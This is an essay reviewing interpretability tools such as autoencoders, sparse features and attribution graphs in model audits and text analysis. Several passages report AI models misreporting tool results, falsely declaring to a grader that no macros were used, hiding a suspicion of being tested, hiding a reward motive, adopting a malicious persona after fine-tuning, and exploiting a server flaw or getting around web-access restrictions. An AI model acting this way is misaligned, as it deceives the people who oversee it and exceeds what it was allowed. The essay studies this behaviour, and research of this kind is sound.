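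In two other cases from the same audit, the researchers had more evidence. An automated audit of the model's behaviour had already caught it ignoring surprising tool results, as in the calculation where the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491. The NLA's texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the model intended to deceive. The conclusion about intent depends on the earlier NLA texts not mentioning deception, and an NLA can leave things out.

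In the remaining case, the model kept giving wrong answers to some maths problems, such as 48 when its working repeatedly came to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

The most important NLA finding from this audit concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests are supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and they do this less well if the model can tell it is being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript of this test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA texts for that transcript, however, included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed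 to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers generated an NLA text for each of 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript. A language model graded the texts, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 texts referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten its output never mentioned this. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on its website. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

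These percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If the 50 texts from a transcript were independent, the rule would flag 26% of transcripts when only 0.6% of texts mentioned a test, and 4% when only 0.08% did. The texts aren't independent, but the calculation shows roughly how much a few mentions can raise the percentages. The rule can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model said it suspected a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

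Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so the researchers checked the measure by changing things that should raise or lower it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

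They also steered the model with a direction computed from two matched prompts, one of which stated that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it. I find this less informative, since it mainly shows that an NLA can read back a direction the researchers have just added. The gap between evaluations and real use is large, but some of the NLA texts named the benchmark, and recognising the format of a SWE-bench problem isn't quite the same as believing that someone is testing you.

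Evaluation awareness was already a known concept. Anthropic was looking for it, recent Claude models sometimes state in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and the two matched prompts used for steering are the kind of labelled data used to build a probe. The NLA helped with the narrower question of how often, and on which evaluations, the model represents a scenario as a test without saying so. Reading outputs can't answer that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that probes might, and so might asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer an NLA to asking because a follow-up question invites the model to reason afresh about the whole conversation and relies on it to answer honestly. These arguments are sensible, but a direct comparison with a probe would be more persuasive.

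A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found unspoken reasoning about a grader. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. According to the NLA texts, the model meant the line to mislead whoever would grade the task. A reader could have seen from the rest of the script that the declaration was false, so the NLA again added information about the motive.

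To study such motives, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an artificial task in which the user asked for an odd number but, according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA texts did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the texts described something the model was using. However, small details of the prompt changed the model's answers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

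### What NLAs get wrong

An NLA's statements about a model's motives are hard to rely on because many of its checkable statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model compare each factual claim with the passage. In a typical mistake, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Broad claims about the subject were correct more often than specific details, and most of the false claims were at least related to the passage. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

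These tests cover only claims about the input text. The claims that matter in an audit are about what the model suspects or intends, and no one can check those against the passage. Mistakes that fit the context are a particular problem when looking for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes the text, could in principle draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes. A scenario about blackmailing an engineer looks like a safety test, so the verbalizer might add a suspicion that the activation doesn't encode. The realistic rewrites don't remove this worry, because a prompt that looks less like a test also makes the verbalizer less likely to add that suspicion.

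Suppressing a representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes is a better check. The post *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, on that model's system card, quotes what happened when Anthropic suppressed the representation of being in a test. The model cooperated modestly more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and other evaluations changed little. It therefore seems to use the representation, at least on some tests. The model may behave somewhat better in tests than in use, which would be worrying. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests.

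### A persona learned from bad advice

OpenAI's main case study with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) examined a model in which only some of the behaviour was planted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They had trained it to write insecure code, but not to be malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used SAEs to try to explain the effect.

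The effect extends well beyond code. Training on 6,000 examples of bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar result. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. GPT-4o graded the models' replies to 44 questions that might elicit such answers.

They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using a sample of its pretraining text. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each feature,

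change = (average strength after) − (average strength before)

They kept the 1,000 features that rose most and steered the original model with each one. Ten of them made the model most misaligned while keeping its answers coherent. Subtracting those ten features from the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten features, which ranked tenth by change, the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and on role-play jailbreaks in chats. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for long satirical passages of bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and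 that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues had already found the misbehaviour by reading outputs, and the SAE then provided the explanation. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting a "bad boy persona" or another character. Someone who read enough of this reasoning could have come up with the persona hypothesis without an SAE. The SAE was more useful for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

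Other researchers have found similar representations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. The 2026 study extracts its own persona directions before any model is made misaligned. Subtracting an aligned model's average activation from a misaligned model's also gives a direction, without a dictionary. An SAE breaks this direction into parts, such as villainy and sarcasm, and provides passages that can be used to name them. Wang and colleagues say they reached their findings faster with SAEs than with simpler methods of working with activations, but this is a report of their own experience that others would find hard to check.

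Wang and colleagues had selected features using the 44 questions that Betley and colleagues wrote to bring out the known misbehaviour, so they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activation rose most. An auditor could read 100 feature descriptions in an afternoon and might well notice one about toxic characters. Wang and colleagues did not know whether the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

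They also propose using the feature as an early warning. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose noticeably at 5% bad data. At that level the models still scored 0% for misalignment, which appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

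Both results suggest that a standard set of questions can miss a change inside the model. However, by that stage the researchers had selected the feature because it tracks a particular kind of misalignment, so they were detecting a known concept, a task at which probes tend to do better. It is also unclear whether the warning at 5% is correct. More of the same data would have made the model misbehave, but a developer who stopped at 5% would have had a warning and no misbehaviour on those questions.

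The same study describes a behaviour that the researchers had neither planted nor known about. A version of GPT-4o trained without refusals, for internal use, sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked. This behaviour accounts for part of the model's 7% misalignment score before the bad-advice training, so people could find it by reading the graded answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment was a fairly easy case for their method, because the behaviour was already known and easy to reproduce. They also expected a short fine-tuning run on narrow data to leave a prominent change in the activations, the same advantage that Minder and colleagues found in models with narrow training.

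### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the last word, because it writes one token at a time. The attribution graph instead traced "rabbit" back to features that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the rhyming sound activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these candidate features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

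An attribution graph describes a substitute model made of more interpretable parts, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed its wording to lead towards "habit". They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, even where that spoiled the rhyme. With "green" injected, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. Some effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's words.

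Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA, whose text at the line break included "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, converted it back into an activation, and steered with the difference. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time, and some of its lines were odd. This replication is useful because it used a different tool and model, although the same company ran both tests.

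The finished couplet looks the same whether the model planned it or improvised. A probe trained on line-break activations to predict the word that ended the next line could have detected the plan. But researchers who expect improvisation have little reason to build that probe, and here the unsupervised tool gave them a reason. Earlier studies had found signs of planning in language models, so the unknown was where and how this model did it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model improvises in the rest or the dictionary lacks features for the relevant words.

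### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate, with a feature for sums near 92, and the other deals only with final digits. On the second path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

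Here the model's explanation would have misled anyone who took it at face value. Its mistakes might be more informative, but they would not clearly show which account is right. A rough estimate that was too far off should lead to 85 or 105 instead of 95, but a person using the school method also gets 85 after forgetting to carry the 1.

The researchers then found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active on many texts with no obvious connection to sums. In a table of astronomical observations, earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so minute 45 was a reasonable prediction for its end. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9,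 the prediction changed to 1998, as expected because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. This supports the feature's role in addition, although it tests only the path that computes the final digit.

This case comes closest of those here to a tool finding something nobody had thought to look for, since nobody collecting examples of addition would include journal citations. But a probe trained on ordinary sums might also have responded to the citations if someone had run it over a large collection of text, as the researchers did with the probe that detected ChatGPT's punctuation. The unsupervised method provided a feature for this particular step and a reason to see where else it was active.

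### What recent system cards add

Companies usually release a major model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks, and some cards now include interpretability findings. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. From its interpretability analyses, Anthropic concludes that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Interpretability therefore helped explain behaviour that Anthropic had already found through behavioural tests. The explanation is useful because the remedy depends on whether the model is aware that it is breaking a rule.

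Behaviour also appears to have driven the most important change in Anthropic's overall assessment. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low". In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious incidents, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web access. People can find actions like these by reading logs.

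Interpretability has a larger role in measuring evaluation awareness in the newest models. In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 along with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the company's current method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's belief about being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 got such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

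The models' outputs showed the same tendency. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The white-box score agrees with what one could learn by reading the outputs, though it could still add information, since it is meant to capture suspicions that the model doesn't voice. But the judge works from a written definition of evaluation awareness, so the tools are measuring a concept that Anthropic named beforehand, and a probe would be an obvious alternative for that task. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no information about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The suppression experiment on Opus 4.6 shows one way to measure that.

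### Missing failures and self-audits

Case reports are a poor guide to how often a tool succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples, which come from that quarter, are a biased sample. Readers of an audit need a similar figure. If an NLA suggested 20 possible causes for odd behaviours, and researchers spent a week checking each one and found only one was right, the published case might look just like the story of the Russian replies. Nobody outside the company would see the 19 weeks spent on wrong suggestions. A language model asked to suggest causes might do as well with less work, or it might do much worse, but we can't tell which from the successes alone.

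The companies also audit their own models. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, built its NLA, chose the transcripts, and designed the checks. Claude models rewrote the test prompts and judged the NLA's factual claims. The researchers have reasons to be careful, and they published results that make their tool look worse, such as its high rate of false claims. But they also hope to confirm certain hypotheses, and they decide when a check is good enough.

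Outside testers could help if they had the right access. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. To test a claim like the one about the Russian replies, an outside group would need the model's activations, an NLA for it, and its training data to search for the cause. The persona explanation is easier to examine from outside, because other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models, so anyone can measure how often the method goes wrong, but this would not show whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test.

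## Hypotheses drawn from text collections and scientific models

Evidence from applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to text collections is easier to check than those case reports. The data are often public, and the outcome being explained is countable, such as clicks or votes. Researchers can also run a rival method on the same data and score every suggestion on held-out texts.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a thorough test of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, is one of the two successes that Peng and colleagues cite as evidence that SAEs suit discovery. Movva and Peng worked on both papers, so comparisons by other groups are especially useful.

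### From headlines to hypotheses

The main example uses headlines from Upworthy, a website that showed different visitors different headlines for the same article to test the wording. For each test, Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and asked what distinguishes them. Both headlines advertise the same article, so its subject can't explain the difference in clicks. The researchers used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 for the final test, with no headline appearing in both the training pairs and the final test.

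An OpenAI embedding model first turns each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text. The researchers then train two SAEs on these embeddings. The SAEs therefore learn what varies among Upworthy headlines, and their dictionaries can be tiny, with 256 features in one and 32 in the other. Larger dictionaries tend to learn narrower concepts, and combining the two sizes predicted clicks better.

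The next step selects features. For every pair, the researchers subtract one headline's feature strengths from the other's and fit a regression that predicts the winner from the differences. The regression minimises

prediction error + λ‖ω‖₁

where ω contains one weight per feature. The second term is the L1 penalty again, this time on the weights. The researchers adjust λ until exactly 20 features keep a weight.

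GPT-4o then names each of the 20 features. It reads ten headlines that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what the first ten have in common. It writes three such descriptions per feature. GPT-4o mini marks 200 headlines according to each description, and the researchers keep the description whose marks best match the feature's activations. One feature is named "mentions being surprised or shocked".

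The final test does not use the SAE. GPT-4o mini marks whether each held-out headline contains each of the 20 named concepts, and a regression on those marks shows which concepts still predict the winner after controlling for the other 19. Fifteen of the 20 concepts passed the significance threshold of 0.0025, which includes a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

### What predicted clicks

Headlines that refer to being surprised, shocked or unprepared won about 16 percentage points more often than headlines that don't, and so did headlines about embarrassing or uncomfortable situations. Headlines that ask the reader a question won 12 points less often, those about environmental issues 15 points less often, and those about good works in a community 16 points less often. Each concept is a weak predictor by itself, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. All 20 together reached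 0.69.

Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, so a difference in clicks between two headlines is an effect of their wording. However, it did not randomize the concepts within headlines, so a headline that mentions surprise may also be vaguer or shorter than its rival. The regression adjusts only for the other concepts on the list. "Surprise causes clicks" is therefore still a hypothesis, which an editor could test by writing pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

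Other researchers had already studied this dataset, which makes it a good place to look for new findings. Batista and Ross had used a language model to propose five hypotheses about these headlines, and people had validated each one. Those five hypotheses reach an AUROC of 0.59 on the held-out pairs. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raises it to 0.70, and all 15 stay significant. Earlier work with word lists had found that headlines get more clicks when they contain negative words and fewer when they contain positive ones. HypotheSAEs linked clicks to more specific concepts, namely embarrassment, offensive behaviour and community projects. These discoveries are unidentified answers, meaning familiar concepts that nobody had connected to the outcome so precisely.

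### Against topic models, phrase counts and prompting

Movva and colleagues tested three rival methods on the same task, using three datasets and generating 20 hypotheses with each method. BERTopic is a topic model, which groups texts with similar embeddings and labels each group. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer of neurons, then uses a language model to name the neurons. HypoGeniC, the closest of the three to simply asking a language model, gives the model labelled examples, asks for hypotheses, and revises them using the examples they get wrong.

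| Method | Upworthy headlines: significant hypotheses, AUROC | Yelp restaurant ratings: significant hypotheses, R² | Party of speakers in Congress: significant hypotheses, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15, 0.69 | 15, 0.76 | 15, 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the best rival produced 24. HypotheSAEs lost one comparison, on Yelp, where HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (a higher R²). But those hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs proposed food poisoning, dishonest business practices and rude staff, which a restaurant owner could act on.

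The count of significant hypotheses overstates the variety of the findings. Six of the 15 from Yelp concern poor service or badly behaved staff in slightly different words, and two of the 15 from the headlines concern surprise. With 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can distinguish hypotheses that a reader would treat as one idea.

The researchers also tested the methods on data with known answers. They marked Wikipedia articles and bills from Congress as positive if they belonged to any of several topics, then checked whether each method recovered the topics. HypotheSAEs beat NLParam and HypoGeniC by a wide margin. BERTopic, which is built for finding topics, came much closer to HypotheSAEs, and on the bills its labels resembled the true topics more than HypotheSAEs' labels did.

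HypotheSAEs' advantage over prompting may not hold today. HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, while HypotheSAEs named its features with the stronger GPT-4o. To limit costs, the researchers also gave HypoGeniC and NLParam at most 20,000 training examples, though this was far more than either method's creators had used. Current language models can read many more examples at once and reason about them better. They would also help HypotheSAEs name its features, but they should help methods that rely on the language model for ideas even more.

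On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92. HypoGeniC and NLParam both have a language model read every training example for every hypothesis, whereas an SAE computes all its features in one pass. BERTopic was cheapest at $0.19, although HypotheSAEs costs about the same if the researchers skip the comparison of candidate names.

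Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with phrase counts, using 300 phrases, each typical of one party, from a study of Congress by Gentzkow and colleagues. Counting those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raises it to 0.74, and 28 of them still matter after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. "Oil companies" is a Democratic phrase, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether speakers were praising or attacking the companies. HypotheSAEs proposed the more specific "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

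The same dataset shows that a concept can pass the final test without being an interesting discovery. The strongest Republican marker on the list is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", followed by committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and handled much of the routine business. The finding is correct, but it reflects which party held the majority, and only someone who knows Congress would see that. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that the selection step adjusts for variables the researcher supplies. A researcher could use it to set aside procedural speeches, but only after noticing that they were a problem.

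### What a poor name costs

Movva and colleagues also prove a result about the step from feature to name. Suppose that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts on which a feature is active and texts on which it isn't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for the named concept. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the name fits. It is the smaller of how often the feature is active when the concept is present and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share of texts on which the feature is inactive. If a feature predicts the outcome and its name fits closely, the name must predict the outcome too.

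The guarantee is weak for effects as small as those in the headlines. For example, a feature might be active on one text in ten and separate winners from losers by 0.16. If its name fits with m = 0.9, the named concept's separation can fall short of the feature's by at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so it must be at least 0.05. If m is 0.79, the possible shortfall is 0.23, which is more than 0.16, so there is no guarantee. In practice, the method relies on the held-out test.

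An experiment on the Yelp reviews shows how much the choice of name for a feature matters. For each of the 20 chosen features, the researchers generated ten names and compared the best-fitting with the worst-fitting. The best names together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained 61%. One feature's best name, about disputes over billing or refunds, predicted ratings, while its worst, about a restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, had no significant link to them. If the researchers had generated only the worst name, they would have missed a true finding, as could have happened with the feature for Italian items.

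They also traced where predictive information is lost. On Yelp, most of the loss came from naming the features. On the speeches, none came from naming and all of it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features, so the dataset probably holds more than 20 findings. On the headlines, the AUROC fell by 0.08 between the embeddings and the full SAE, before any selection or naming, so the embeddings contained information about clicks that the dictionaries did not capture. Larger dictionaries didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines.

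*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on an outside collection of text, then runs statistical tests on the features it computes for the researcher's data. This keeps the source of the hypotheses separate from the data used to test them, but the SAE may lack features specific to a small, unusual collection.

### What people reward when they rate chatbots

Companies train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and this training can reward things nobody intended. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to describe seven datasets of such choices without specifying in advance what to look for. Their method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. For example, if the paired answers never differ in politeness, the choices can't show whether raters care about it.

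In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. One was the use of several paragraphs with headers.

The most important finding is that users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A model trained on those votes would learn not to refuse harmful requests. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples and reported a 37% gain in safety, with no loss of general performance.

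This experiment goes further than a held-out correlation because it measured the effect of changing the data. It confirms that the votes against refusals matter, but it doesn't show that an SAE was necessary. A language model, if asked what chatbot users might wrongly reward, would very likely mention their dislike of refusals. An engineer could then have marked refusals in the data and counted the votes. The SAE may still have saved time by showing which of many plausible preferences were present in this dataset.

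### Comparing models by what they write

The features of an SAE trained on one model can also describe text written by another. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the highest activation of each of the 65,536 features in a Goodfire SAE. To compare models, they gave them the same prompts and looked for features that appeared in many more of one model's answers than in the others'. A language model renamed the top 200 features and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses, and another language model checked each hypothesis against every answer.

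On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to programming problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often when a system prompt stated that it was being evaluated. A version of the Vicuna model adapted to handle images had a stranger habit of inserting irrelevant sentences about "everybody" or "nobody". Few people would have thought to test for this in advance, though anyone who read enough of the model's answers would have noticed it.

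Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE method with two versions of an alternative in which a language model reads pairs of answers, lists the differences, and then summarises or groups them. The SAE method's hypotheses had larger differences in frequency on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE method saves the most when comparing many models, because each answer has to pass through the reader model only once.

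The SAE also did well at finding concepts that occur together. The researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as baseball rules explained in slang and Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them inconsistently and changed its answers when the researchers shuffled the texts. This advantage is fairly convincing, since counting every pair of SAE features can't miss a text in the middle of a long prompt.

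In a case study, the same team searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot, and found that maths prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its replies. The behaviour was unanticipated, and anyone can verify its cause. Counting repeated phrases in the training data might also have found it, because it is a fixed phrase.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for places where one model predicts text better than another. They took about 80 million words from books, code, websites and academic papers. For each word, they combined a 768-number embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. They scaled up the probabilities so that the features would depend on them, then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on the combined data. They kept the features whose strongest examples showed a clear gap between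 the models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name them.

Average prediction quality hid many of the differences between models. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model predicts ordinary text much worse than the original. Yet 17 of the 26 features that separated the two marked text that the chat version predicted better, such as particular narrative styles and grammatical constructions. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same average prediction quality, but comparing them produced the most features.

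To test whether these features also predict what the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts generated by each of two models. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 0.05 level and went in the predicted direction. The researchers didn't correct for testing eight strings, and only three of the eight reported p-values would pass a corrected threshold of about 0.006. BehaviorBox's main experiments include no rival method, so they show what an SAE can find in this setting but not whether a simpler method would find it too.

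### The same comparison without an autoencoder

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested the LLM baseline more carefully in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Neel Nanda is an author of both this study and the one by Jiang and colleagues. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. The researchers embed these differences, group similar ones, and have Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis. They drop any group in which less than 65% of the differences point to the same model. Their SAE pipeline followed that of Jiang and colleagues with some changes, such as letting the reader model see the prompt as well as the answer. Both methods generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 others.

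They also objected to the earlier way of scoring. Let f be the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies, and a the share of those on which it points to the right model. A score based on the difference in frequency is equivalent to

f × (2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported the fraction of prompts a hypothesis applies to (f) and its accuracy (a) separately, and had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

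The comparison of the SAE and language-model methods covered three pairs of models. In the first pair, one version of a Qwen model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the fine-tuned version gives harmful advice. The language-model method described this directly, while one SAE hypothesis described more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's replies were far shorter, at 68 tokens on average against 496. Length is a property of the whole reply, so a method that records each feature's highest activation could easily miss it.

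The second pair involved a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Neither method found the assumption. The researchers later established that the model never stated it in response to these prompts, so no method that uses only outputs could have found it there.

The third comparison used two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted differences, and both methods reported undocumented changes. The newer release used tables more often, which a direct count confirmed (13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%). The language-model method described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation, which was also real.

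Across the three pairs, the methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were about equal in how often they applied and how interesting they seemed. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, and its own data supported a larger share of them. These results fit those of Jiang and colleagues better than the title suggests. In that earlier study, the SAE had its clearest advantage when comparing one model with many others, and hypothesis quality was otherwise similar, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs.

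Their result therefore applies only to describing how two models' written answers differ. They did not test HypotheSAEs, the data on human preferences, correlations within a collection, or the word-level comparisons in BehaviorBox. They also can't measure what both methods missed, because no one has a full list of the differences between two real models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the hypotheses for both methods and then judged them, so any difference it tends to miss would be absent from both lists.

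### Proteins and genomes

Scientists also train language models on biological sequences, where a feature may correspond to something nobody has described. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and compared the features with biologists' labels for proteins in a public database. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known concepts such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts, while individual neurons covered only 15 concepts. These matches recover known annotations and show that the features track real biology.

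Simon and Zou also used features to fill in missing labels. If a feature reliably marks a known type of site and is active on a protein without that label, the database may be incomplete. The concept is already known, and only the fact about that protein is new. Other features matched no label, and a language model proposed descriptions for them. These features come closest to new concepts, but their descriptions are hard to check because the database has no matching labels.

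Adams and colleagues (2025) took an approach more like that of Movva and colleagues. They trained linear probes on SAE features to predict properties such as a protein's stability under heat, then looked at which features the probes relied on. Some of these features matched known causes of the property, but for others they could only suggest that an unknown mechanism might be involved.

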